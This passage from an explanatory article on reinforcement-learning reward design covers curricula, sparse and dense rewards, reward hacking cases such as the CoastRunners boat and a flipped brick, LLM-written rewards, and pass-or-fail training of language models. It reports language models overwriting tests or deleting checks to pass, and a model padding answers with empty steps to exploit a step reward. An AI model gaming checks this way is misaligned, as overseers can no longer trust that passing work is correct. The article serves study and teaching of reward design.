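The agents also differed in what they could achieve once the guidance was gone. A wrestler then only has to beat an opponent of similar skill, so it has both wins and losses to learn from. The arm has to come within a small distance of a target, however unskilled it is. If it couldn't yet do this reliably when its guidance stopped, it had almost nothing left to learn from, which would explain the 0%. The landing task fits this explanation, since agents there could learn from the goal reward alone and starting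 with guidance did them no harm.

How the reward changed may also have mattered. Bansal and colleagues faded the early reward gradually, while Park and colleagues switched all at once. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends guiding early exploration with distance rewards and tapering them as the policy learns. It warns that an abrupt change can disrupt the agent's estimates of future reward.

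Vastola, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Curriculum Learning Depends on Reward Sparsity and Competing Optima*, analysed a model that shows why timing matters. In its simplest form, the agent chooses a number, with some random noise, and earns reward for landing near a target. A dense reward falls steadily with squared distance. A sparse reward is a narrow bump around the target, and noise in the agent's choices makes the bump effectively wider:

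(effective width)² = (width of the bump)² + (size of the noise)²

By their formulas, an agent that starts six widths from the target needs more than 100,000 times as long to get there as one that starts three widths away. With the dense reward, doubling the distance adds only about 20% to the time. (Both figures are for getting within a tenth of a width.)

If effort is also penalized, a second optimum appears at zero, where the agent does nothing. Vastola and colleagues call this quitting. The schedules that worked began with so much noise that the bump covered a wide area and quitting was not a separate optimum. They then reduced the noise once the agent had moved towards the target. Reducing the noise too early left the agent stuck near zero, and reducing it too little left the agent short of the target.

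The model supports the order that Bansal and colleagues used, as long as the change doesn't come too early. It can't test Park and colleagues' explanation, because its agent doesn't store past experience or learn to estimate future reward. But its best schedules also begin with broad exploration, which Park and colleagues think their agents gained from starting without guidance.

A designer may do better to add some reward terms, such as effort penalties, only after the agent can do the task. *Decoupling Task and Behavior* (2026) trains simulated robots on the task rewards first and, once the policy has largely settled, adds terms for how they should behave. This did substantially better than using the full reward from the start. The method also stores both rewards for every step, so that early experience remains usable after the switch. In Park and colleagues' procedure, by contrast, each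 record keeps the reward that applied when the agent collected it, so for a while after the switch the agent learns from a mixture of old and new rewards.

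## A racing boat, a tipped brick and the people who write rewards

Adding a reward term at the right moment doesn't help if the term measures the wrong thing. Designers often can't measure what they want, so they use a reward proxy, a quantity that usually goes with it. A racing game's score is a proxy for racing well, and a brick's height is a proxy for having picked it up. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) uses the term reward hacking for behaviour that maximises a proxy while bypassing or damaging the intended objective.

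### The boat that never finished

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most players try to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game gives points only for hitting targets beside the route, not for progress along the course. OpenAI used the score as the reward and assumed it would reflect the aim of finishing.

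The agent found a lagoon with three targets that reappear after a boat knocks them over. It learned to turn in a large circle and hit the targets just as they came back. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, yet it scored 20% more on average than human players. The crashes were part of a learned policy that earned more reward than racing, even though they look like flailing.

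A bonus for finishing could fix this, but its size is hard to choose. Suppose the course has 50 targets worth a point each and takes 100 seconds, while a circle in the lagoon takes 5 seconds and earns 3 points. In 100 seconds, circling earns 60 points and racing earns 50. If the game stops then, the bonus has to exceed 10 to make racing the better choice. If the game runs for 200 seconds, circling earns 120 and the bonus has to exceed 70. To choose a large enough bonus, the designer needs to know about the lagoon and how long the boat could stay there.

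DeepMind (2020) describes the points for targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy. Potential-based shaping would avoid this. If the potential were the boat's distance along the course, a full circle in the lagoon would gain nothing. But the designer would have to measure that distance, whereas the game already supplied the score.

OpenAI also proposed having the agent imitate people, most of whom try to finish the race, or having people judge its attempts. A third option was to train the agent on many racing games, from which it could infer that finishing usually matters. But OpenAI warned that, because many games penalize leaving the road only slightly, an agent trained this way might wrongly conclude that leaving the road never matters much.

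With a reward of 1 for finishing and 0 for everything else, the boat would have earned nothing by staying in the lagoon. But learning would have been harder, because an untrained boat would earn nothing until random steering took it round the whole course. The boat would also get the same reward for a clean win as for finishing last and on fire. Discounting would favour a faster finish, but it would penalise the fire only if the fire slowed the boat down.

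### The brick that the arm turned over

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. Each episode lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds. The table shows the most detailed of the rewards they compared.

| Stage | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Fingers moving towards the first brick | 0 to 0.125, depending on distance |
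| Fingers in position around the first brick | 0.125 |
| First brick at least 3 centimetres above the table | 0.25 |
| Holding the first brick and moving it towards the second | 0.25 to 0.5, depending on distance |
| Bricks stacked | 1 |

While Popov and colleagues were designing these terms, the arm learned to flip the brick over, because the grasping reward used the wrong reference point on the brick. If that point is on the underside, turning the brick upside down raises the point by the brick's height without the arm having to hold anything. In the final version, the brick must be at least 3 centimetres above the table, which they say is possible only if the arm is holding it.

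In another failed design, the arm picked up the brick but didn't stack it, because there was a gap between the grasping reward and the stacking reward. Suppose the arm is holding the brick with 100 steps left, stacking takes 10 steps without any reward, and a failed attempt loses the brick for good. Holding on earns 0.25 per step, or 25 in total. A successful attempt earns 1 on each of the remaining 90 steps. Trying is better only if the chance of success is above 25/90, or about 28%, and an arm early in training has a much lower chance. The block-stacking arm that stopped after placing one more block was in a similar position. The reward for moving a held brick towards the other one helps to fill this gap.

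Popov and colleagues compared a binary reward with shaped rewards on this task. When they rewarded only the finished stack, the arm learned nothing. Adding the reward for lifting the brick taught it to grasp, but very slowly. Adding the reward for reaching made this much faster, but the arm still didn't learn to stack. With all the reward terms in the table, it learned the full task in under 10 million steps, which would take 16 real robots less than 10 hours.

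The binary reward worked once Popov and colleagues started each episode at a random point along a successful attempt by an already trained controller. Every agent then learned to stack within a million steps. But somebody first had to produce a controller that could do the task, or a human demonstration of it. Starting some episodes with the brick already in the gripper took less preparation, but the binary reward still failed.

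However, a binary reward would not have prevented the flip. The grasping term is already a pass-or-fail test of height, and if it measures the wrong point on the brick, a brick lying upside down on the table can pass.

### Thirty designers and a small grid

The boat and the brick became well known because they failed visibly, so they are weak evidence of how often designers make mistakes. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, studied that question with a task small enough to check every reward. Their 30 participants came from four American research universities, and all had researched, used or studied reinforcement learning in depth. Each had an hour to write a reward, choose an algorithm and its settings, and train an agent. They received $40, plus $10 if their agent finished in the top ten.

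The task takes place on a grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's goal is to avoid being hungry for as many of its 200 steps as possible. It is hungry whenever it did not eat on the previous step, and it can't eat while it is thirsty. At each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and once thirsty it stays that way until it drinks. Each participant's reward consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. The table compares the true measure of success with one participant's numbers.

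| State of the agent | True measure | One participant's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.3 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | 1 | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 |

The participant had chosen the numbers by asking how good each state was. But an agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking earns 0.3 per step. If the food is nine steps away, the longest distance on the smaller of the study's two grids, walking there earns 2.7, each meal earns 1, and walking back thirsty loses 9. The trip earns more than the same time spent drinking only if the agent eats more than 16 times before it gets thirsty. That happens on about one trip in 15, so the best policy under this reward is to keep drinking and never eat.

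Sixteen of the 30 participants (53%) misstated the task in this sense, submitting a reward whose best policy did worse on the true measure in at least one layout of the grid. When the food and water were in neighbouring corners, 25 of the 30 rewards were correct, so a designer who tested only that layout would have missed many of the errors.

Most participants (83%) talked about how good or bad individual states were, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. Booth and colleagues consider this the main cause of the errors. The sumo wrestlers' permanent bonus for standing had the same fault. Nearly all participants (97%) shaped their rewards, which was unnecessary because every available algorithm could learn from the true measure.

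Booth and colleagues then looked for rewards that participants had fitted to one algorithm. They trained new agents on every reward each participant had tried, using standard versions of three algorithms. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was correct in the easier layouts, 15 (68%) had rejected a reward that did much better than their submission with at least one of the three algorithms. One participant's early reward led to a total of 138,092 steps without hunger during training with DDQN, a form of deep Q-learning, while the reward they submitted led to 1,031.

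The designers had reason to do this, because the study offered a bonus for how well one agent performed with one algorithm. It becomes a problem when other researchers use the reward to compare algorithms, because the comparison then favours the algorithm the designer happened to use.

A larger experiment without participants suggests the problem is common, at least on this task. Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 rewards by how well Q-learning did with them, once with a discount factor of 0.99 and once with 0.8. The rank correlation was 0.07, which means that for two rewards picked at random, the rankings would agree on which is better only about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When they ranked 107 of the participants' rewards under four different algorithms, the rankings mostly agreed no better than that. Both results come from a single small task, and Booth and colleagues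 say other tasks need the same study.

### Cars that should have stayed parked

A driving agent has to balance many goals, such as progress, safety, comfort and obeying the law, with no agreed measure of success. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers on the subject and proposed eight checks for flaws in a reward, most of which don't require a trained agent.

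One check compares a car that crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked, which almost everybody would prefer. Knox and colleagues could calculate both total rewards for nine of the papers, and in seven of them the crash scored higher. This mistake is easy to make. If a reward function gives 1 point per kilometre and subtracts 3 for a collision, crashing halfway through a 10-kilometre trip scores 5 − 3 = 2, while staying parked scores 0.

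They then calculated how often a car could crash before driving became worse than parking. If p is the chance of arriving safely, the two are equally good when

p × (total for arriving) + (1 − p) × (total for crashing) = (total for staying parked)

For the reward above with a collision penalty of C, this becomes

10p + (1 − p)(5 − C) = 0

The car gets a reward of 1 per kilometre and a penalty of C per collision, so it breaks even at one collision every C kilometres. A designer who wants at least 100,000 kilometres between collisions therefore has to set the penalty at 100,000.

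None of the nine rewards required a car to drive even as safely as a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. Under the strictest, driving would still score higher than parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues roughly estimate such drivers do. They say real-world standards don't fit one of the nine, which came from a racing video game. They added up the rewards without discounting, though most of the papers used it in training. Discounting would usually make the crash penalty count even less against the reward for progress, because the penalty comes later.

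A designer might keep the collision penalty small to help the agent learn. A beginner crashes all the time, so a realistic penalty may teach it to stay parked, as the underpowered car on its hill learned to leave its engine off. Knox and colleagues answer that the designer can instead start with a policy that already drives fairly well, or with a low penalty that rises to its true value as the agent improves. In the second case the low penalty is temporary, so the final objective is still correct, much as the wrestlers' early reward disappeared before the end of training.

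Thirteen of the 19 papers also rewarded particular ways of driving, such as keeping to the middle of the lane, overtaking or not changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. In one paper, the researchers noticed their cars missed the best line round a track because the reward kept them in the middle. Knox and colleagues relate this to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. They also object to the term "reward hacking", because it implies the agent is at fault for correctly maximising a flawed reward.

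Knox and colleagues found few spectacular loopholes like the one the boat exploited in the lagoon, perhaps because designers had already removed them through tuning. All eight teams that described their methods to them had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the agent's driving looked satisfactory. That process fixes only the faults that show up in training. Three years later, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still found that research on self-driving cars paid too little attention to reward design.

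### Routes, manners and weights

Human bias enters these rewards in three ways, and they need different remedies.

A reward term can contain a guess about how to reach the goal. A designer who rewards the arm for closing its fingers around the brick assumes that any such grip will work for stacking, but Popov and colleagues found that some grips did not. Designers include these guesses to speed up learning, so they can write them as potential-based shaping or remove them later.

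A reward term can also express the designer's view of what good behaviour looks like, such as a humanoid keeping its arms at its sides. Such a term is meant to change the best policy, so it should not be written as potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged. The useful test is whether people who see the behaviour agree with the designer, including in unusual conditions. For example, one robot crossed narrow beams best with its arms stretched out.

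Even if every term is sensible, the weights may be wrong. They set how much of one thing the agent should give up for another. The driving rewards rightly penalised collisions, but by the wrong amount. Such mistakes are hard to see in a list of numbers, so it helps to add up the reward for whole episodes, as Knox and colleagues did. The participant whose agent drank for ever would have found the error within a minute by comparing two such totals.

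A single reward term can combine all three biases. A penalty for changing lanes reflects the designer's guess about how to avoid accidents, preference for tidy driving, and decision about how much delay to accept for it.

### Why a bare goal isn't neutral

Designers want some of this bias. A car that earns reward only for arriving gains nothing from braking gently, keeping its distance or saving fuel, unless these help it arrive. Leaving a term out of the reward sets its weight to zero, which is also a judgement and often a worse one than a rough guess.

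Knox and colleagues therefore separate outcomes that people care about from hints on how to achieve them. If the weights are right, a car that saves fuel by arriving a minute later has improved, because both fuel and time matter. But if the car is rewarded for staying in the middle of its lane and risks more collisions to do so, it has sacrificed safety for something that doesn't matter. The distinction is less clear in practice, since a passenger may well feel more comfortable in the middle of the lane.

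A test of success can be a flawed proxy too. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) cites language models that got passing scores for faulty programs by overwriting the tests or deleting the parts that checked the result. The arm also passed its test when it pressed its box into the table so that the box popped out onto the target, and the blocker passed when it won by lying on the ground.

The argument for a bare goal is that it has fewer parts to get wrong. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out that each shaping term gives the policy something new to exploit. On that view, terms for safety or style are worth the risk, because without them the agent has no reason to behave well. A hint about the route is worth it only if the agent can't learn without one, as with the brick.

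### Eureka: a language model writes the reward

If experts make so many mistakes, a program might write better rewards. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, gave the job to GPT-4, a language model made by OpenAI. Their system works in rounds:

1. GPT-4 receives the source code of the simulator, without any existing reward, and a short description of the task. It writes 16 reward functions as computer code.
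2. The system trains an agent with each reward that runs and scores the agent with a separate measure of success, called the fitness function.
3. GPT-4 receives the best reward of the round, its score, and a record of how each term's value changed during training.
4. GPT-4 writes 16 revised versions, and the cycle repeats.

The record of separate terms shows GPT-4 what to change. If one term stays flat throughout training, for instance, the agent isn't learning from it. Giving GPT-4 only the fitness score lowered the average result on nine of the tasks by 28.6%. Revising rewards also worked better than writing the same number in one go.

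Ma and colleagues tried Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with 10 kinds of robot, and compared its rewards with those the tasks' designers wrote. They report that Eureka's rewards did better on 83% of tasks, with an average improvement of 52%. The 83% probably includes some ties, because it corresponds to 24 of the 29 tasks, the same number on which they say Eureka matched or beat the human reward. Eureka did worse on 5 of the 20 tasks for a pair of robot hands.

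Eureka and the human rewards each had an advantage in the comparison. Eureka ran five rounds of 16 rewards and repeated this five times, so it could try 400 rewards for each task, while Booth's participants tried about four in their hour. But the learning algorithm's settings had been tuned to suit the human rewards. Automated trial and error, like a person, can fit a reward to one algorithm. All the training used PPO, so the results don't show whether Eureka's rewards would work with another.

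Eureka's rewards were generally unlike the human ones, especially on the hardest tasks. In a few cases the two were negatively correlated, meaning that Eureka's tended to penalise what the human ones rewarded, and Eureka's still did much better. Some of the human designers' assumptions were evidently unnecessary or harmful.

The machine's own terms can be strange. Ma and colleagues print a revised reward for turning an object in a robot hand to a given position. It subtracts 0.2 times a penalty on the object's speed of rotation, w:

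penalty = exp(−5(w − 0.5)) if w is above 0.5, otherwise 0

The penalty for spinning is largest just above the speed limit and fades as the spinning gets faster, the opposite of what a person would expect. It subtracts 0.12 from the reward at a speed of 0.6, but only about 0.001 at 1.5. The system selects rewards by the results of training, so it can keep a term that doesn't do what its name suggests.

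On the tasks that Ma and colleagues chose for this test, human rewards revised by Eureka worked better than either the original human rewards or those Eureka wrote alone. They suggest that people are good at knowing which quantities matter but less good at turning them into a reward. A simulated hand also learned to spin a pen using a reward from Eureka, but only with a curriculum in which it first practised turning the pen to random positions and then trained on the spinning sequence. A hand trained on the sequence from scratch didn't complete a single cycle.

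### Whether the bias goes away

Eureka writes the reward, but people still define success because they wrote every fitness function. For the two-handed tasks, that function was a binary test. In one experiment, Ma and colleagues had a person watch a simulated humanoid run and describe in words what to improve, and Eureka revised the reward accordingly. The resulting humanoid ran a little more slowly than the one from the original search, but a large majority of 20 viewers preferred it. Its gait was safer and more stable, which the fitness function had not captured.

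In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) started from an instruction to win in the racing game while obeying the rules of motorsport and showing good sportsmanship, with no fitness function. A language model wrote the rewards, and another model compared the trained drivers in pairs, using video and driving data, to pick the best. Its judgments matched those of human judges 74% of the time, nearly as often as the judges agreed with one another (79%).

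After each of four rounds, one of the researchers commented on the best driver. In all ten repetitions, the final driver kept its collisions and time off the track within the researchers' limits. Three of these drivers also finished higher on average than GT Sophy, a driver that beats top human players and whose reward experts had refined over a long period. When a language model wrote the comments instead, only three of ten drivers stayed within the limits. The system could apparently write a reward for speed by itself, but it needed a person's comments to achieve acceptable sportsmanship.

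Here too, generated rewards that resembled the human-written one, GT Sophy's, didn't do clearly better than others. After the researchers adjusted the weights, the generated rewards correlated almost perfectly with the best of them. The language model kept using much the same ingredients, so ten rewards from it aren't independent designs.

Machine-written rewards also contain mistakes that people often make. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, write rewards for grid puzzles. In one puzzle, the agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. One of the rewards for this puzzle gave the agent 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent walked in circles and solved the puzzle only about 5% of the time. The table gives average success rates for four of the paper's tasks.

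| Task | Goal only | Written by people | Language model, one attempt | Language model, with revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key, door and goal on a larger grid | 2% | 100% | 58% | 98% |
| Key in a corridor | 12% | 29% | 31% | 87% |
| Crossing a gap in lava | 64% | 63% | 38% | 54% |
| Goal in one of four rooms | 27% | 18% | 20% | 23% |

Revision helped most on tasks with clear intermediate steps that the agent rarely completes by chance. On the last two tasks, the agent already reached the goal fairly often, and every added reward lowered the average. On the lava task, though, the human-written reward did almost as well as the bare goal.

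The revisions still relied on human knowledge, but it was now in the instructions instead of the reward function. In each round, Wang and colleagues gave the language model their own list of common failures, such as rewards that accumulate without progress. Success in the corridor fell from 87% to 12% when the model received only the numerical results and a request to improve, and to 71% when it received the list but no diagnosis of the particular reward. In a stricter comparison, the model received the same guidance on its first attempt. Wang and colleagues then found no reliable benefit from revision across three language models and two tasks.

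Human and machine designers may have different strengths. *PCGRLLM* (2025) compared the rewards they wrote for generating game levels. Human rewards worked better when a level had to meet several conditions at once, and machine-written ones worked better when the requirements were mainly about spatial layout. The paper proposes that a language model write a first version and a person adjust the weights. Booth's participants struggled with adjusting weights, so the person would need a way to check the reward totals.

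Some systems also automate the measure of success. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) has a language model derive the measure from a written description of the task. A person's assumptions enter through the description, and the language model fills in whatever the description leaves out. People's assumptions also enter rewards learned from their judgements. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five high-quality models that score language models' answers, and found that problems with length, flattery and overconfidence persisted despite earlier work on them.

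*Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (2025) goes further and trains the model that proposes rewards. The proposer earns reward when agents trained on its proposals do well on a validation test, so the rewards it learns to write depend on that test. If the test were the CoastRunners score, the proposer would learn to write rewards that send the boat to the lagoon.

Another response is to assume that the reward is wrong and limit the damage. Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning*, train an agent to do as well as possible under the worst reward in a range around the designer's own. They treat rewards that differ only by potential-based shaping as the same, so the search for the worst one ignores differences that can't affect behaviour. Their agents lost less performance than others when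 the reward changed. The designer still has to choose the reward at the centre of the range and the width of the range.

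## Language models trained on pass or fail

A language model can also be an agent trained by reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes this training as central to systems that reason in writing before they answer, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. The model reads a question, writes out its reasoning and gives an answer. A program then checks the answer, either by comparing it with the known result in mathematics or by running the model's code on test cases in programming. A right answer usually earns 1 and anything else earns 0. The model is the policy, each token (a word or part of a word) is an action, and each answer is an episode with a single reward at the end.

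### Sixteen answers to one question

In a widely used method called GRPO, the model answers the same question several times. Each answer gets a score relative to the others in its group, its advantage:

A = (r − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes the tokens of an answer more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative. This is close to the update rule in the first section, but it uses the group's average instead of the expected return.

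Suppose the model gives 16 answers and one is right. The mean reward is 1/16, or 0.0625, and the standard deviation is 0.242. The right answer gets an advantage of 0.9375/0.242, or about 3.9, and each wrong answer gets −0.0625/0.242, or about −0.26. If eight answers are right, each right answer gets +1 and each wrong one gets −1, so a rare success has a much larger effect than a common one.

If all 16 answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and, as with the earlier rule, the model learns nothing from the reward. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. The table shows how often a group of 16 contains both right and wrong answers.

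| Chance that an answer is right | Groups that give a signal |
|---|---|
| 50% | nearly 100% |
| 10% | 81% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 0.01% | 0.16% |

*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a training run on a task far beyond the model's ability. The reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps because every attempt in every group failed.

### A puzzle family the model had never solved

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) found a way to train a model on puzzles it had never solved. Their benchmark, DELTA, includes puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game about factories that sort robots. Each robot carries a strip of coloured tape, and the model has to write a program for the factory using two kinds of parts. One kind removes the colour at the front of the tape and sends the robot a different way depending on that colour. The other kind adds a colour to the end of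 the tape.

The researchers invented the programming language and wrote new puzzles, so the model could not have seen the solutions before. In the type of puzzle they studied most closely, a program must accept a robot if its tape contains a given pattern, such as green-green-red-blue-blue, and reject it otherwise.

Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion parameters, solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts at each. Sun and colleagues then trained it on 742 puzzles from the family, using 48 puzzles per training step and 16 attempts at each. They compared three rewards.

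| Reward | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 if the program passes every test, otherwise 0 | No progress |
| The fraction of tests passed | Improved for about 100 steps, then levelled off with under 0.01% full solutions |
| The fraction of tests passed, then pass or fail | Under 1% full solutions for about 450 steps after the switch, then a sudden rise to about 100% |

Partial credit was necessary at the start because it can give different scores to incorrect programs. If half the robots in the tests should pass, a program that accepts every robot scores 0.5, and one that correctly rejects some of them scores more. The model can learn from this difference before it has written a correct program.

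The switch to pass or fail was necessary because partial credit also rewards programs that are nearly right. Suppose that in a group of 16 programs, one passes every test, seven pass 90% and eight pass 70%.

| Programs | Advantage with partial credit | Advantage with pass or fail |
|---|---|---|
| The one that passes every test | 1.8 | 3.9 |
| The seven that pass 90% | 0.9 each | −0.26 each |
| The eight that pass 70% | −1.0 each | −0.26 each |

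With partial credit, the seven near misses have a combined advantage of 6.0, over three times that of the full solution. Most groups contained no full solution, so training on those groups reinforced only the near misses. That is a problem if a correct program needs a different design, because the near miss is then a local optimum. With pass or fail, the model changes only when a group contains a full solution, and it then moves towards that solution.

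The model was probably improving during the 450 flat steps. If 0.01% of attempts succeeded after the switch, 768 attempts per step would produce a success about every 13 steps. Each success makes similar programs a little more likely, so successes gradually become more frequent. A success rate that doubled every 50 steps would take about 330 steps to rise from 0.01% to 1%, and that rise would look flat on an ordinary chart. Sun and colleagues describe the sudden rise as the moment when the model discovers the key strategy, but steady compounding could account for part of it.

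Saving successful programs and adding them to later groups made the rise start earlier, but the model then improved more slowly. Showing the model which tests it had failed also made the rise start earlier, but training became less stable.

### When the warm-up is unnecessary or not enough

Sun and colleagues saw the same long wait and sudden rise with a 14-billion-parameter model, and with the 4-billion-parameter model when it learned to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. The smaller model solved a few of these tasks before training, so the pass-or-fail reward worked without a warm-up. Its success rate jumped to about 70% at around step 200.

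Partial credit failed on a harder family of factory puzzles. The fraction of tests passed rose a little and then levelled off, and the model never wrote a full solution. A reward for passing tests helps only if programs that pass more tests tend to be closer to a solution the model can find.

Easier puzzles can replace partial credit, but only if they teach something relevant. Sun and colleagues trained the model on basic puzzles, then on one of two intermediate families of similar difficulty, and finally on the pattern puzzles with the pass-or-fail reward. The model learned to solve nearly all of the pattern puzzles after practising on a related kind of pattern, but made little progress after practising on puzzles that treat the colours as digits of a number.

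In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a path-finding task that it never solved at first. The model reads a list of connections that describes a star with ten branches of ten points each, and must write out the path from the centre to a given tip. Prakash and Buvanesh tried a plain pass-or-fail reward, two kinds of reward for intermediate steps, and a method that encourages varied answers. The model still never succeeded with any of the four.

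Mixing in an equal number of stars with five branches of five points solved the problem, with no change to the reward or the algorithm. Some easier stars did not help. With two long branches, the model learned to check only two branches before it answered. With five very short branches, it learned to look up the answer directly in the list. The model did learn the hard task when Prakash and Buvanesh mixed all the sizes together, so they advise including every available difficulty instead of guessing which one will work.

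Prakash and Buvanesh suggest that easier examples teach the model skills, such as following a branch to its end and then going back. The model can then search among combinations of skills instead of combinations of single tokens, which leaves far fewer possibilities to try. They tested one small model on one artificial task and leave open whether the result extends to mathematics or programming.

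### Travel plans and missing paragraphs

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared four rewards on a more practical task. The model searches for flights, hotels and restaurants, then writes a travel plan that has to meet every requirement, such as a budget. The dense reward added up several measures, including the fraction of requirements met. The semi-sparse reward gave credit for meeting all the requirements of one type, and for full success. The sparse reward was pass or fail. The staged reward moved from dense to sparse during training. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 test requests that each model fully satisfied.

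| Model size (parameters) | Before this training | Dense | Semi-sparse | Pass or fail | Staged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 6.9 | 33.1 | 30.1 | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| 3 billion | 12.2 | 47.0 | 48.2 | 46.6 | 49.9 |
| 7 billion | 19.7 | 62.8 | 58.9 | 60.9 | 57.0 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that small models need staged rewards and larger ones do better with dense rewards. Many of the gaps are too small to firmly support this, because a two-point difference on 1,000 requests can easily be chance. The staged reward trailed by almost six points on the largest model, which is less likely to be chance. The pass-or-fail reward was never the best, but it was always within about three points of the best.

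The sparse reward could do this well because the models had already learned from 1,198 successful examples written by a stronger model. Before that, their success rates were between 0% and 0.1%. Afterwards, the smallest model succeeded 6.9% of the time. At that rate, about 44% of groups of eight attempts would contain a success if all requests were equally hard. The examples served the same purpose as partial credit in the factory puzzles. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the mix of training requests mattered more than the reward. It succeeded on 25.9% of the test when trained only on hard requests, compared with 49.9% when trained on a mix of easy, medium and hard ones.

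A dense reward can also make a model worse at other tasks. Wu and colleagues tested the models on general questions that required searching Wikipedia. The largest model's average score fell from 41.9% to 36.7% after training with the dense reward, but rose to 42.9% with the semi-sparse one. They attribute this drop to rewards that are too dense and too specific to the task. But the pass-or-fail reward also lowered the score, to 38.7%, so density can't be the whole explanation.

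In *Document Reconstruction Unlocks Scalable Long-Context RLVR*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that the effect of partial credit depended on the model. They removed between two and eight paragraphs from long documents, shuffled them, and trained models to put them back in order. One reward gave credit only for a perfect order. The other also gave credit for the fraction of paragraphs in the right place, as long as the model used each paragraph exactly once. With eight paragraphs, a random order has a 1 in 40,320 chance of being perfect but puts one paragraph in the right place on average.

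The two rewards worked about equally well for Llama-3.1-8B, but the all-or-nothing reward was much worse for Qwen2.5-7B. Xiao and colleagues suspect that rare successes made Qwen's training unstable, but they did not test this. Both models also had easier documents to learn from, since a random order of two paragraphs is right half the time.

### Rewarding the steps

A designer can also reward a model for the steps of its reasoning. In a common approach, a second model, called a process reward model, estimates whether each step is correct. The model in training can then learn which part of a long answer went wrong, whereas a reward for the final answer treats every step alike.

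In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. Rewarding correct answers raised the share of test problems it solved from 24.9% to 30.6%. When the researchers added a reward for each step of a solution, the share fell to 11.2% after the first pass through the training data, and later fell further.

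The model had learned to add steps that did nothing, some of them just a single word or an emoji. The process reward model gave these steps low but positive scores, and the model could write any number of them. A correct answer earned 5. If an empty step scores 0.12, as one of the printed examples did, 42 of them earn more than a correct answer. The wrestlers with a permanent bonus for standing had a similar incentive to keep a bout going.

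Gao and colleagues proposed two repairs. The first, Clip, subtracts a threshold η from each score and removes anything positive:

step reward = min(score − η, 0)

A good step then earns 0 and a bad one loses reward, so adding steps can't increase the total. The second, Delta, subtracts the next step's score from the current one. For an answer with four steps, the step rewards are

(score 1 − score 2) + (score 2 − score 3) + score 3 + 0 = score 1

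The total doesn't depend on how many steps follow. The terms cancel much as in potential-based shaping, but the model writes the first step, so it can influence what remains. The guarantee from potential-based shaping that the best policy stays the same therefore doesn't carry over.

With both repairs, the model scored 31.4%, less than one percentage point higher than with the final-answer reward alone. The repairs also helped in nearly all of Gao and colleagues' tests on other models, though usually slightly. Most of the benefit came from preventing the damage that step rewards had caused.

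Later work has tried to give feedback on steps while keeping the reliability of the final check. *VeriGate* (2026) treats reliability as the main problem, because a process reward model is itself trained and can be biased or wrong. *ConsensusBench* (2026) divides a problem into intermediate results that a program can check as reliably as the final answer, instead of judging the quality of steps. The tests in DELTA also gave partial credit without a trained judge. However, *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) warns that feedback on steps can lead to unstable training and overlong reasoning unless something limits the whole answer.

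Another approach measures how much a step improves the chance of success. The algorithm takes an unfinished answer, lets a model complete it several times, and counts the successes:

value of a step = success rate after the step − success rate before it

An empty step earns no reward because it doesn't change the chance of success. But if every completion fails, the estimated chance is zero before and after every step, so no step earns a reward, even though the reward is designed to be dense. Two of the methods that Prakash and Buvanesh tested on the star puzzle had this weakness.

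Prakash and Buvanesh tried to fix this by having stronger models, which already solved most of the hard stars, complete the answers. About half of the steps or more then had a nonzero value, but the model in training still failed and often filled its answers with repeated characters. They think the stronger models worked too differently for the stronger models' useful steps to help the weaker one much.

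### New methods or better use of old ones

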